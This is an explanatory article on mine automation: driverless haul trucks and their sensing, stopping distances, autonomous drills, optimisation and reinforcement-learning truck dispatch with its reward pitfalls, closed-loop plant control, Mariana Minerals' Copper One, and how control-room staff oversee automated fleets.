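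In a trial by Otsuki and colleagues, cones and a mannequin behind dust still gave strong echoes. But the ground behind the dust gave weak ones, so the dust filter might also discard a dark object in a dense cloud. They published pictures but no detection rates, which makes that risk impossible to judge.

Caterpillar also uses learned software to tell dust from obstacles. Jagath Samaraweera, a Caterpillar consultant, says the trucks originally stopped nearly 200 times a day for dust and that, thanks to machine learning, they no longer even slow down. That is a large gain in production, but the number of stops measures only false alarms. A mine would also need to know how often the software mistakes a real obstacle for dust, and Caterpillar gives no figure for that.

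Learned models can also identify the objects they detect if the training data included such objects. Otsuki and colleagues note that a standard model from public roads recognises cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians. It has no category for a bulldozer, a rock or a berm (a bank of earth along the edge of a road). The truck may still stop for an unrecognised shape, because the lidar can detect a solid object without identifying it.

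### At the shovel and the dump

When the truck reaches the loading area, a person takes over part of the decision. According to Komatsu's *Autonomous haulage system* page, the loader's operator marks the loading position on a touch screen, calls the truck in, and later releases it. In Hitachi's system, the loading position also comes from the excavator, and software then works out a route to it. If the operator doesn't respond, the truck waits. The truck therefore needs approval for this step, although the rest of its cycle runs without it.

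Keeping a person here is practical because the shovel moves as it digs, so the right position for the next truck may be several metres from the last one. The shovel operator can see the rock face and already has to decide where to dig.

A truck dumping into a crusher can use the same approach every time because the crusher stays in one place. The dumping point for waste keeps moving, whether the truck tips it over an edge or into separate heaps on flat ground. The system assigns a point, and the truck reverses to it and raises its bed. People sometimes step in here too. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) describes one mine where controllers had to tip loads remotely after an assignment failed, and had to check the signal light at the dump first.

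### When the signal disappears

Trucks respond to a lost signal differently depending on their design. A Hitachi truck needs no radio contact within its permitted section, so it can keep driving to the end of that section. It must stop there if it still has no contact, because it cannot get permission to enter the next one. Other trucks stop as soon as they lose the connection. This is simpler, but a poor network can leave trucks stopped throughout the pit.

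The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) recommends using systems that fail to a safe state and checking any equipment the mine itself supplies, including Wi-Fi and positioning systems, against the builder's safety requirements. The truck's maker may have no control over the radio mast the truck depends on.

A stopped driverless truck isn't always safe to approach. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe an "exception" mode in which the truck applies all its brakes but can drive off again when the cause of the stop clears. Workers need to suspend the truck before they climb aboard. In one Western Australian incident, two trucks moved because nobody had suspended them.

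### Making manned vehicles visible

Driverless trucks share the pit with bulldozers, graders, water carts and the light vehicles that supervisors drive. Hamada and Saito assume 2.5 manned vehicles per truck in their network estimate, so 40 trucks would work among 100 manned vehicles. The central software cannot reserve road for these vehicles in the same way, because nobody can specify in advance exactly where a grader driver will go.

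Each manned vehicle carries a satellite receiver and a radio that report its position. The software draws a buffer area in front of the vehicle. If this area overlaps a section reserved for a driverless truck, the driver gets a warning and the central software orders the truck to slow down or stop. The driver also has a screen showing which sections of road the trucks have reserved. On Komatsu's version, a bold line extends from each truck along the path it is about to take.

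These measures depend partly on the driver, who may misread the screen or miss it while looking at the road. They also depend on every vehicle carrying working equipment. Komatsu therefore wants mines to keep unauthorised vehicles out with signs and barricades. Equipment World reports that Komatsu also puts an emergency button in every vehicle that stops all the driverless trucks at once. The Department of Mines and Petroleum goes further and recommends separating driverless trucks from manned work where possible.

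Radar and lidar provide a second layer of protection because they can detect a vehicle that is not transmitting, but they need a clear line of sight. A pickup behind a berm at a junction may be invisible to the lidar until it pulls out, while its radio can report its position much earlier. People on foot are harder to detect because they are usually smaller than a vehicle and carry no transmitter.

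### Why the map must match the ground

The map gives the truck directions and also determines which surface counts as road, how fast the truck may go, and where it may meet other traffic. Haul roads usually stay the same for days or weeks, according to Otsuki and colleagues, but loading and dumping areas change continuously as machines dig and pile up rock. Someone has to keep updating the map to match these changes.

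The map may show a road that is no longer usable, like the closed road to shovel B, or allow a movement that people on the ground don't expect. Before one collision in Western Australia, staff released a new turning loop in the control system, but nobody marked the junction on the ground or told the driver of a water cart that trucks would use it.

Sensors catch only some of these errors. They are best at detecting things that stick up, while a trench or a crumbling edge may return no echo. Even when sensors measure the ground correctly, the right response depends on the truck. Otsuki and colleagues give the example of a rut 30 centimetres deep, which a truck may be able to cross, and a rock 30 centimetres high, which it should avoid. In the Canadian oil sands, Caterpillar had to adapt its software so that trucks would drive through ruts in soft, snowy roads, because a truck that treated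 the ruts as obstacles would stop and could get stuck.

### How far ahead must a truck detect an obstacle?

Good detection is of little use if the truck cannot stop in time. Its stopping distance has two parts: the distance it covers before the brakes take hold, and the distance it covers while slowing down. With speed *v* in metres per second, reaction time *t* in seconds and braking rate *a* in metres per second squared:

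stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*)

A loaded truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour (11.1 metres per second) on a level, dry road would need 36 metres to stop if the software and brakes together took one second to react and the truck then slowed by 2.5 metres per second every second. It would cover 11 metres before braking and 25 metres during it.

The wet-road calculation assumes a braking rate of 1.5 metres per second squared. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report an incident that provides a rough check. An unloaded truck going down an overwatered ramp at 47 kilometres an hour lost traction and stopped nine seconds later, an average braking rate of about 1.5. A loaded truck on level ground could brake faster or slower than this, because it would not have the slope working against it, but a full load can reduce the braking rate. If the brakes supply a fixed force, doubling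 a truck's total weight halves the rate at which it slows. Komatsu's most common autonomous model carries 290 tonnes, according to Power Progress' *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (2026).

| Speed | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 12 m | 16 m |
| 40 km/h | 36 m | 52 m |
| 60 km/h | 72 m | 109 m |

These figures are illustrative, and a real mine would use braking tests of its own trucks on its own ramps. The required sensor range grows quickly with speed. In this example, going from 20 to 40 kilometres an hour triples the stopping distance on a dry road, because braking distance rises with the square of speed.

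The sensors need to reach further still if the obstacle is moving towards the truck. On the wet road, the truck takes about 8.4 seconds to stop from 40 kilometres an hour. A pickup coming the other way at the same speed, with a driver who doesn't brake, covers 93 metres in that time. The truck would have to detect the pickup about 146 metres away to stop before they met.

The same calculation can also give a safe speed for a known sensing range. If dust cuts the reliable range to 30 metres, the truck should go no faster than 36 kilometres an hour on the dry road and 29 on the wet one. The software can apply such a limit only if it has a good estimate of the grip. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that control room operators can't observe the road surface directly and rely on people in the pit to tell them when to slow the trucks. If a water cart has just soaked a ramp and nobody reports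 it, the truck may still be driving at its dry-road speed. If it starts to slide, hard braking may not be the best response.

### Cameras instead of a surveyed map

Pronto, a San Francisco company founded by engineers from the driverless-car industry, began with a different design. International Mining's *Pronto on next level fleet autonomy* (2022) describes trucks that used cameras and neural networks (a type of learned model) but no lidar or radar. The networks classify objects, find the berms, and identify the usable part of a muddy road. The software then chooses a speed to suit the conditions. A loader operator can mark the loading position by holding up the bucket, and the truck plans its own route there.

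This design relies less on a person to redraw the map whenever the shovel moves. Pronto says its trucks at a limestone quarry in Texas work without "rigid pre-mapping" and adapt to new loading and dumping points without an engineer. The quarry moved more than two million tons in under eight months, or over 8,000 tons a day. That is roughly a tenth of what the Bagdad mill grinds, and it shows that the system can sustain production at a modest scale.

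But the contrast with map-based systems is smaller than the slogan suggests. A person must still drive each route once so that the system can store it, according to Equipment Finance News' *Pronto deploys autonomous haulage at Heidelberg quarry*, and the trucks navigate by GPS as well as by camera. Manned vehicles in the quarry carry small transponders, much as they would in a Komatsu or Hitachi mine. The main difference is how much the truck can work out about the ground between stored points. It does this with a learned model, whose mistakes are harder to trace than an error in a map. Pronto has published tonnages but no error rates.

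Pronto has also changed its view of cameras, at least for the largest trucks. In 2022 its chief technology officer, Cat Culkin, told International Mining that the cameras did slightly better than the human eye in fog and snow. In February 2026 the company added versions with lidar and radar. North American Mining's *Pronto releases AHS Editions autonomous haulage group* (2026) reports the company's explanation that a 400-ton truck needs a longer detection range than cameras can provide, and that fog, dust and snow often stop camera-only systems from working. Pronto still sells the camera-only version to quarries, where trucks are smaller. The stopping-distance calculation supports this reasoning, although Pronto hasn't disclosed the range of either version.

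The two approaches may converge further. Pronto and Hitachi Construction Machinery signed a memorandum in July 2026 to work together on mine automation, but Pronto has not announced a combined product. Otsuki and colleagues expect learned models to eventually handle the whole task, from camera image to planned path. For now they recommend keeping separate modules, partly because so little training data exists from large trucks on rough ground.

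### Drilling to a plan

An autonomous drill rig makes fewer decisions than a truck. Before it starts, an engineer produces a drill plan that fixes the position, angle and depth of every hole. These choices determine how the rock will break when the crew fires the explosive, and the rig is not allowed to change them. People also set the boundary within which the rig may move.

The rig then works through the plan without approval for each hole. At a copper mine in Utah, Sandvik's AutoMine system drives the rig to the next hole, positions it, starts the hole through the loose surface rock, drills, adds or removes lengths of pipe, and finishes the hole, according to Mining Connection's *Mariana Minerals, Sandvik Partner to Pioneer Autonomous Drill Operations* (2026).

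A drill rig is levelled before it starts drilling because a tilt of one degree would put the bottom of a 12-metre hole about 21 centimetres from where the engineer wanted it. Onboard software can level the rig using a conventional feedback calculation, adjusting the jacks until a tilt sensor reads zero.

The rig has the most freedom in how hard it pushes and how fast it turns the bit. The software can push harder in hard rock to keep the hole advancing, and it can ease off if the bit begins to bind, before the pipe jams. An engineer can program both responses as fixed rules, without a learned model. Mariana Minerals, which owns the Utah mine, describes the combined system as one that learns, but the learning it describes is in models that use data from the drill to help with blast design, maintenance and production planning. The announcement does not specify whether any learned model controls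 the drill itself.

One operator can supervise several rigs, and the rigs can keep drilling through lunch breaks and shift changes. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a mine that reported a 37% higher drilling rate, but the figure comes from the mine's conference presentation and they give no details of the comparison. Rigs move slowly, so a serious collision is less likely than with a truck. The rigs still depend on people to enter the right limits. At one Western Australian mine, someone entered the wrong boundary, and an autonomous rig drove past a line of cones into an area where a manned drill was working. Workers who saw it called the control room, and the rig stopped about 15 metres away.

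## How does software run a truck fleet or a processing plant?

A driverless truck can find its own way to a shovel, but the central software decides which shovel. One way to choose is to compare the driving time plus the queueing time for each shovel, as in the earlier example with shovels A and B. That rule applies to only one truck at one moment. A fleet of 40 trucks that each take 30 minutes per trip needs a new assignment every 45 seconds, and each assignment changes the queues for later trucks.

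### Dispatch as a sequence of decisions

Researchers describe problems like this with four terms. The state is the information available when a decision is due, such as the position of each truck and the length of each queue. An action is one possible assignment, such as sending this truck to shovel B. The reward is a number that scores the result. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "take the smaller total time" or "always send truck 7 to shovel A".

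*Challenges of Applying Deep Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Dispatching* (2020) treats each truck that needs an assignment as a separate decision-maker, and each shovel and dump as a possible action. The goal is to avoid long queues and "starvation", when a shovel stands idle because no truck has come. One common policy sends each truck to the destination with the fewest trucks, counting both those waiting and those on the way. Trucks on the way matter because a shovel with four trucks approaching will soon have a queue, even if it has none now.

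Fixed pairings of trucks and shovels dominate in practice, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum-inspired Adaptive Direct Policy Guidance for Truck Dispatching* (2025). They are easy to run, but when a shovel stops for maintenance or blasting, its trucks wait too unless somebody reassigns them.

### Searching for the best plan

In classical optimisation, an engineer writes the goal and the limits as equations for a solver. This kind of program set the benchmark in the *Sim2Schedule* tests. It has an advantage over a simple rule as soon as two trucks need work at about the same time.

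Truck 1 can start loading at B after 9 minutes or at A after 11. Truck 2 can start at B after 10 minutes, if it is free, or at A after 20. Loading takes 5 minutes. A rule that handles one truck at a time sends truck 1 to B, so truck 2 has to wait there until minute 14, and the two starting times add up to 23 minutes. A solver that considers both trucks sends truck 1 to A and truck 2 to B. Truck 1 then starts two minutes later and truck 2 starts four minutes sooner, which reduces the total to 21.

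Engineers can also set conditions that every plan must meet. *Exact algorithm for autonomous dump truck routing in open-pit mines* looks for the schedule with the least total working time for all trucks at a coal mine. The schedule must also bring in coals that balance the energy content of the blends the mine sells.

*OpenMines* (2024), which introduces an open-source simulator for comparing dispatch methods, describes the dispatch problem as moderate in size, so computing power isn't usually the obstacle. Its main criticism is that most methods ignore sudden events such as breakdowns. If a shovel fails at 9:05, a plan that was optimal at 9:00 may be useless, and the solver has to run again with new data.

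### Learning by trial and reward

Reinforcement learning does most of the calculation in advance. The software makes thousands of assignments in a simulated mine, receives a score for the results, and gradually shifts towards the choices that scored well. After training, it needs only a quick calculation to turn the mine's current state into an assignment.

Q-learning is a standard way to do this. It keeps a value, Q(*s*, *a*), for taking action *a* in state *s*. The value estimates the total reward from that action and from good choices afterwards. After each action, the software revises its estimate:

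new Q(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the next state, and max Q(*s′*, *a′*) is the highest value of any action available in that state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expression in square brackets is the gap between what happened and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap the software corrects in each update.

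Suppose the reward is 40 minus the length of the trip in minutes, so shorter trips score higher. In the current state, A has a value of 50.1 and B has 50.0. During training the software sometimes tries the lower-valued action, to find out whether its estimate is right, and this time it sends the truck to B. The trip takes 28 minutes and earns a reward of 12. The best action in the next state has a value of 45. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9:

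50.0 + 0.1 × [12 + 0.9 × 45 − 50.0] = 50.0 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 50.25

After one good trip, B now ranks above A. Then a bank slumps across the road to B. The next truck has to turn back and go to A, so its trip takes 40 minutes and its reward is zero. If everything else is the same, the new value of B is 50.25 + 0.1 × [0 + 40.5 − 50.25], or about 49.3, and A ranks above B again.

Whether this is sensible learning depends on what the state includes. If the state doesn't record whether a road is open, the software now rates B lower on every day that looks similar, including days when the road is clear. A mine may also stop training the policy before using it, to keep the policy's behaviour predictable. The policy would then learn nothing from the closure and could keep sending trucks to B.

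A table that lists values for every state soon becomes too large. If each of nine shovels can have between zero and five trucks waiting, the queues alone have 6⁹, or about ten million, combinations. Deep reinforcement learning therefore uses a neural network to estimate the values, or to score the actions directly, so that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones.

Timing is another difficulty. The 2025 paper on truck dispatching points out that ordinary methods of this kind assume equal intervals between decisions, while the intervals in a mine are irregular. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, a reward one decision away loses a tenth of its value whether that decision comes after ten seconds or five minutes. Rewards also arrive late, since a poor assignment may not cause a queue until several trucks later.

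### A simulated week at a copper mine

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Policy for Haul-Truck Dispatch* (June 2026) shows how much such a policy can improve on a rule of thumb. The researchers built a simulator of the Sungun copper mine in Iran, with 40 trucks of 30 tons each, nine excavators and one dumping area. Travel, loading and dumping times varied at random, and trucks could break down. Whenever an empty truck became available, the policy chose its next excavator. The reward was a fixed upper limit minus the length of the trip, the same form as in the worked example.

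The team compared the trained network with random assignment and with a rule that ranked excavators by factors such as priority, distance and queue length. Over 6,000 simulated truck trips, the network averaged about 17% more production per trip than the rule. The researchers attribute this to less waiting and better use of the excavators. Adding trucks brought diminishing gains because the nine excavators could load only at a limited rate.

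A 17% gain would be worth a lot to a mine, but it came from an easy comparison. The researchers did not test the network against an optimisation solver, which could also have anticipated queues. They used only one random starting point for the network, so we can't tell how much the result would vary if they trained it again from a different one. The policy kept its advantage when they made truck loads up to 20% larger or smaller. Changing travel times would have been a harder test, because it alters when trucks arrive and where queues form. The methods section lists travel times among the inputs to vary, but the results cover only load capacity.

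The simulator's daily count of completed trips closely matched the real mine's. This supports the simulator's overall production level, but a simulator can get the daily total right and still put the queues at the wrong excavators. The paper presents the work as a simulation study, not a field deployment.

### When tonnes are the only goal

The Sungun reward depends only on the length of the trip, so a short trip with poor ore scores higher than a longer one with rich ore. The researchers acknowledge that they used a single objective and left out ore grade and the state of maintenance. A reward based only on tonnes has the same weakness, and a few invented figures show how large the loss can be.

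A truck carries 200 tonnes and works for ten hours. A round trip to the near shovel takes 20 minutes and brings ore with 0.3% copper. A round trip to the far shovel takes 30 minutes and brings ore with 0.6% copper. The plant runs best on an even blend of the two ores, which contains 0.45% copper.

| Assignment | Trips | Tonnes of ore | Average grade | Tonnes of copper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near shovel only | 30 | 6,000 | 0.30% | 18.0 |
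| Even blend | 24 | 4,800 | 0.45% | 21.6 |
| Far shovel only | 20 | 4,000 | 0.60% | 24.0 |

A reward based on tonnes favours the near shovel, which delivers the most rock and the least copper. The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty when the grade misses the target, but someone has to choose its size. The near shovel misses the target by 0.15 percentage points and leads the even blend by 1,200 tonnes. With a penalty of 5,000 tonnes per percentage point, it loses 750 tonnes and still wins. The even blend wins only if the penalty exceeds 8,000 tonnes per percentage point.

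Rewarding the software for tonnes can also make queues worse. If a shovel loads a truck every 4 minutes and the rest of the trip takes 24, seven trucks keep the shovel busy. With ten trucks, the shovel still loads 15 an hour, but every truck waits 12 minutes per trip. The tonnage is the same, so the reward gives the software no reason to send the three extra trucks elsewhere or park them. Real trip times vary, so a spare truck will occasionally fill a gap, and the reward would slightly favour the longer queue.

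Tyres are a less obvious cost. Manufacturers rate large tyres by the average load on the tyre multiplied by the truck's average speed, because heavy loads and long fast runs build up heat. Suppose a tyre is rated at 1,300 and carries an average load of 60 tonnes. On ordinary hauls the truck averages 20 kilometres an hour, which gives 1,200. A truck that stayed on one long flat haul would average 24 kilometres an hour, which gives 1,440 and overheats the tyre. It could safely spend about 40% of its shift on that haul. But the mine moves the same tonnage whether one truck does all the long trips or several share them, so a reward for tonnes won't make the software rotate the trucks.

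The software worked as designed in all of these cases. The policy maximises the number it was given, and the engineers left something out of that number. *Truck Fleet Dispatching in Open Pit Mines Using Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Noriega and Pourrahimian, 2023) describes dispatch as a way both to cut operating costs and to meet operational targets, which is closer to what a mine needs. Classical optimisation can go wrong in the same way if its equations omit the blend. But it lets an engineer require the correct blend instead of penalising deviations from it, so no amount of extra tonnage can outweigh a wrong blend.

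Omissions like these are common in the research. *Transition to intelligent fleet management systems in open pit mines*, a review in the March 2024 issue of *Mining Technology*, checked earlier studies of reinforcement-learning dispatch against 29 widely used dispatching features and found that the studies had neglected 60% of these features, or about 17. In 2026, the Sungun study still left out ore grade and maintenance.

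### From the simulator to a working mine

A policy that works in simulation may fail at a mine even if its reward function is correct. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching through Execution Semantics* (2026) gives three reasons, which apply to industrial dispatch in general.

Software that runs a truck fleet has to use live data that arrives at different times. A simulator can freeze the whole mine while the software decides, but at a real mine a truck's position may be two seconds old while the queue length is forty seconds old. The software may then count a truck twice, once on the road and once in the queue. Live systems also often lack an explicit check on which actions are possible, so the software may choose a shovel that has just shut down. It is also hard to work out what caused a result. If the software sends a truck to destination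 B and a dispatcher redirects it to destination A, the length of the trip is little evidence of whether B was a good choice.

The paper proposes a software layer between the policy and the equipment. The layer gives the policy one consistent snapshot of the data, checks that the chosen action is allowed, and cancels the decision if critical news arrives before the system commits to it. It also records the intended action separately from what the equipment did. The layer could stop a truck from leaving for the closed road if somebody had reported the closure.

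Many studies use a real mine's data without controlling its trucks. The coal-scheduling work mentioned earlier used data from a mine in Holingol, Inner Mongolia. *露天煤矿多干线运输系统无人卡车实时调度策略*, a Chinese paper on real-time dispatch of driverless trucks, used production data from the Yimin coal mine to build a simulator. The paper accounts for the production lost when trucks are reassigned often, which few simple dispatch rules do.

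*A dynamic truck scheduling framework for open pit mine production* reports that its framework cut truck waiting time by 30.4% and transport cost by 12.6% in a case study of another Inner Mongolian coal mine. The framework uses search methods, not reinforcement learning, to reassign trucks after a fault. The paper presents its findings as theoretical guidance and technical support for mines.

*Risk-Tolerant On-Site Dispatch for Autonomous Mining Truck Fleets With Uncertain Failure Signs* (2026) reports field trials at an open-pit mine, again with classical optimisation. Its method applies when there are early signs, such as a truck's engine running hot, of a failure that may never happen. The solver produces a Y-shaped plan. All the trucks follow the stem until it is clear whether the failure will occur, then take one of the two branches. The mine doesn't need to estimate the probability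 of failure, which is useful because it may have too few similar cases to do so.

Learned software has also been tested at a working mine, but for a narrower decision. *Cooperative Right-of-Way Assignment for Autonomous Mining Trucks at Multiple Open-Pit Mine Intersections* (February 2026) uses neural networks to decide which truck goes first at a junction. The method treats several junctions together, because letting one truck through can cause a queue at the next, and adjusts how much the rewards at neighbouring junctions count. The researchers tested it in simulation and at a large mine in Inner Mongolia.

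The trials on failing trucks and on junctions both report success, but their abstracts give no figures for tonnes or waiting time. Neither tests whether a learned policy assigns trucks to shovels better than a solver at a live mine, which an operator would need to know before switching.

### Closing the loop in a plant

Closed-loop control of a plant starts in the same way as the advisory software at Bagdad. A model predicts the effect of each setpoint, and an optimiser chooses the best one within set bounds. The plant's ordinary control system then applies that setpoint directly, adjusting pumps and valves until the measurements match it. The cycle then repeats with new readings.

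A hypothetical plant grinds 1,000 tonnes of ore an hour. The ore is 0.4% copper, so it contains 4 tonnes of copper an hour. For each tonne of ore, the plant currently adds 22 grams of a chemical that helps the copper minerals stick to bubbles. The chemical costs $5 a kilogram. At a copper price of $13,000 a tonne, recovering one more percentage point of the copper is worth $520 an hour.

| Dose (grams per tonne) | Predicted recovery | Extra copper revenue per hour | Extra chemical cost per hour |
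|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 85.8% | – | – |
| 24 | 86.3% | $260 | $10 |
| 26 | 86.5% | $364 | $20 |
| 28 | 86.5% | $364 | $30 |

Of these doses, 26 grams per tonne is the most profitable. But the mine caps the dose at 25 and limits each change to 1 gram per tonne, so the optimiser sends a setpoint of 23. The control system opens the dosing valve until the flowmeter shows 23 kilograms an hour. When the effect appears in the recovery readings, the optimiser compares it with the prediction, corrects the model and calculates the next step.

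Small steps leave time to check the model against the plant's response, and frequent correction lets a fairly crude model work well. The model may be a set of physical equations, a simple formula fitted to plant tests, or a neural network.

Correction works only if the measurements are sound. If the instrument that measures recovery sticks at a low reading, the optimiser may keep raising the dose, with no metallurgist there to recall earlier odd readings. The upper bound would stop the dose at 25, about 14% above where it started, so a well-chosen bound limits the damage even though it can't reveal the fault.

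Hindustan Zinc uses a dosing system of this general kind and reports that it cut chemical use by 4%. That figure covers only chemicals, which are cheap compared with metal. In the invented plant, a 4% cut from 25 to 24 grams per tonne would save $5 an hour in chemicals but lose about $52 an hour in copper. Hindustan Zinc may well have kept its recovery steady, but showing a benefit would also require a recovery figure, ideally from comparing periods with the software on and off while the plant processed similar ore.

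### Copper One

The start-up Mariana Minerals is trying to put trucks, drills and refinery under one software system at Copper One, the mine in south-eastern Utah where Sandvik's drill rigs work. It bought the site in late 2025 and announced the restart of mining in April 2026. The previous owner had stopped mining in late 2024 because of rising costs and trouble recruiting workers, according to the trade site Mining Technology. The refinery kept running throughout.

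The site piles its ore into heaps instead of using a concentrator like Bagdad's. Bacteria and acidic liquid slowly dissolve the copper in the heaps. The refinery then extracts the copper from the liquid and uses an electric current to deposit it as nearly pure metal.

Other suppliers provide much of the equipment's autonomy. Besides Sandvik's drills, the site uses Pronto's driverless-truck system and four-legged robots from Boston Dynamics, which patrol the pit and refinery. Mariana's own product, MarianaOS, is meant to coordinate them. Within it, MineOS covers the mine, PlantOS covers the refinery, and a third part manages construction projects.

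In *Copper One*, an essay republished by one of Mariana's investors, chief executive Turner Caldwell lists drill patterns, haulage routes, ore blending, plant throughput, chemicals and energy use as things for the software to optimise with machine learning and reinforcement learning. The table applies the test of what happens if nobody responds.

| Decision | What Mariana claims the software does | Recommends or acts? |
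|---|---|---|
| Chemical dosing in the refinery | Adjusts it automatically | Acts |
| Refinery maintenance | Flags needs before they affect output | Recommends |
| Assigning trucks and shovels | Automates their coordination | Probably acts |
| Drill patterns and ore blending | Optimises them | Unclear |
| Expansion schedule | Optimises it automatically | Unclear |

Caldwell wants to drive "human-in-the-loop" operation "to near zero", which here means that people would make or approve very few routine decisions. Engineers, geologists, operators and planners would still validate the models, monitor the operation, and do essential tasks that are hard to automate. The mine had roughly 80 employees when it reopened, and Caldwell plans to have more than 300, according to FOX 13 News' *Copper mine in southeast Utah reopens with robots and other autonomous tech*. He argues that the technology creates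 jobs by keeping open a mine that would otherwise be closed.

Realtid's *Här byggs världens första gruva med AI och robotar* reports that Caldwell told Forbes he saw potential to cut refining costs by 30% and mining costs by 40–50%. These percentages apply to separate costs. If a tonne of copper cost $5,000 to mine, $3,000 to refine and $2,000 in other expenses, the savings would be $2,900 to $3,400, or about a third of the total.

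These are only forecasts so far. The results in Caldwell's essay come from Garpenberg, an underground Swedish mine that introduced automation and remote control over 13 years and improved its productivity, diesel use and injury record. Copper One, however, is an open pit. Caldwell also presents Garpenberg as an example of what MineOS is supposed to replace, a slow approach that still relies heavily on people. Its results therefore support automation with people closely involved, but offer little evidence about automation with almost no human involvement.

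Mariana aims to produce 50,000 tonnes of copper a year by 2030. None of the accounts of the restart gives the tonnes mined, the copper recovered or the cost per tonne since April. Total output would be a poor measure of how well the software works, because the target includes copper from recycled scrap and Mariana could raise production by buying more scrap. The refinery also kept producing for more than a year without newly mined ore, so the driverless trucks may have contributed nothing to the copper sold soon after the restart. It would be better to compare the cost of moving a tonne of rock with the cost at the same pit under the previous owner.

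Safety will take longer to judge. The US Mine Safety and Health Administration publishes accidents and violations for each mine, so readers can check the record without relying on Mariana. But 80 people working full time put in only about 80,000 hours in six months. At a rate of two injuries per 200,000 hours, there would be 0.8 injuries on average in that time, and about a 45% chance of none even if the new system made no difference.

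Water use may show what MarianaOS optimises. Scott Stevenson, who runs a guesthouse several miles away, told FOX 13 News that the valley has little water and that state officials had not addressed his concerns about its quantity and quality. Caldwell replied that the technology can reduce the water needed to extract copper. Software that adjusts flow rates and chemicals could do that if its goal includes reducing water use. If the goal covers only copper and cost, and water is cheap, the software could use more water to recover slightly more copper.

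## What can people oversee when they no longer approve each step?

Suppose a mine runs 100 driverless trucks. Each truck completes two cycles an hour and needs two assignments per cycle, one to a shovel and one to a dumping point. The fleet needs 100 × 2 × 2 = 400 assignments an hour, or one every 9 seconds. If a dispatcher took 30 seconds to check each one, an hour's assignments would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, so the mine would need four people on every shift just to check them.

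One dispatcher could approve 400 assignments an hour by clicking "approve" every 9 seconds. That is enough time to see that shovel B has a short queue, but not to radio someone and ask whether the road is open. If 1% of the assignments are wrong, the dispatcher has to find 4 bad ones each hour, and approving everything would be right 99% of the time. This makes automation bias almost reasonable. The record would show that a person agreed to each assignment, even though the dispatcher had checked hardly any of them.

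Careful checking also adds to the operator's work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites a study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's as well. She also points out that a computer can decide faster than a person and take more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. At most, a person can judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

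Under supervisory control, the 400 assignments go ahead without approval, and the person makes a few decisions that shape them, such as closing a road, giving shovel B priority until noon, or slowing every truck on a wet ramp. Closing one road can prevent dozens of bad assignments, which may go ahead if the person forgets to close it.

Nobody has established how much one person can supervise in this way. MSHRAC, a committee that advises the US mine-safety research agency NIOSH, has recommended research into how many alarms and decisions an operator can reasonably handle.

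### The work in a control room

Truck mines often call their control room operators controllers. For *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms*, Chirgwin (2021) observed seven control rooms at four Australian mining companies over six years. She also informally interviewed more than 100 people in the industry and worked as a controller for five months. This gave her close knowledge of the job but, she acknowledges, could have biased her account.

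A controller allocates machines to carry out the day's plan, sets priorities, and changes the allocation when something breaks down. If a truck stops, the controller has to find out why and may need to send someone to recover it. Drivers also ask for access to the area where the trucks run. Somebody has to keep the map up to date too, and some mines give that job to a separate "builder". Building a road on the map takes sustained concentration, and requests for access keep interrupting it.

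Much of a controller's job is talking to people. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) reports on visits to ten mines in Australia, Chile, Sweden and the United States. Controllers had to deal with radio calls, telephone calls and people at their desks, and workers in the pit couldn't tell when a controller was busy. One operator was still clicking through menus to act on a radio request when a second call came in. He said, "Don't they listen to each other," and then had to ask the caller to repeat the message.

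The number of machines per person varies widely, as figures from Haight and Burgess-Limerick's report show.

| Machine | Machines per person | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Haul truck | About 25 | Plans the work and deals with stops and requests |
| Bulldozer | Up to 4 | Assigns a strip of ground and makes the first push by remote control |
| Drill rig | 3 | Supervises, and can take over by remote control |
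| Underground loader | 3 | Fills each bucket by remote control |

People supervise more machines when they seldom have to operate them. One controller, interviewed for a 2020 thesis by Pascoe, gave an average of 25 trucks, but other mines may differ. If each truck needed four approvals an hour, as in the first example, a controller with 25 trucks would face 100 approvals an hour. At 30 seconds each, these would take 50 minutes, leaving ten minutes for all other work.

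Oversight of the bulldozers falls somewhere between approval and full supervision. After the operator's first push, a dozer repeats the work alone, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that the operator must reconnect with it after at most 12 passes. Someone therefore has to look at each dozer regularly but doesn't have to approve every pass. A mine could require similar periodic checks of a truck route or a chemical dose.

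### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She starts with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and tries to eliminate the job. The designer automates whatever is easy to specify and leaves the operator with the rest, mostly watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. Both tasks are harder for a person who is not already controlling the process.

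Watching is harder because even a motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm system must therefore do the monitoring, and somebody then has to notice if it fails.

Taking over is hard because the operator needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have that time. Practical skill also fades with disuse, and the operator may need more of it than usual because something has already gone wrong.

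Automatic control can also hide a fault. Suppose a plant controller holds a chemical flow at 23 kilograms an hour while the dosing valve slowly clogs. The controller opens the valve from 40% to 60%, then to 80%, and the flow on the operator's screen stays at 23. The reading falls only after the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. An alarm for unusual valve movement could warn the operator much earlier. Bainbridge recommends this kind of monitoring.

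Her last irony is that the systems that work best and seldom need a person may require the most spending on training their operators, because they get so little practice on the job.

### Losing track of the pit

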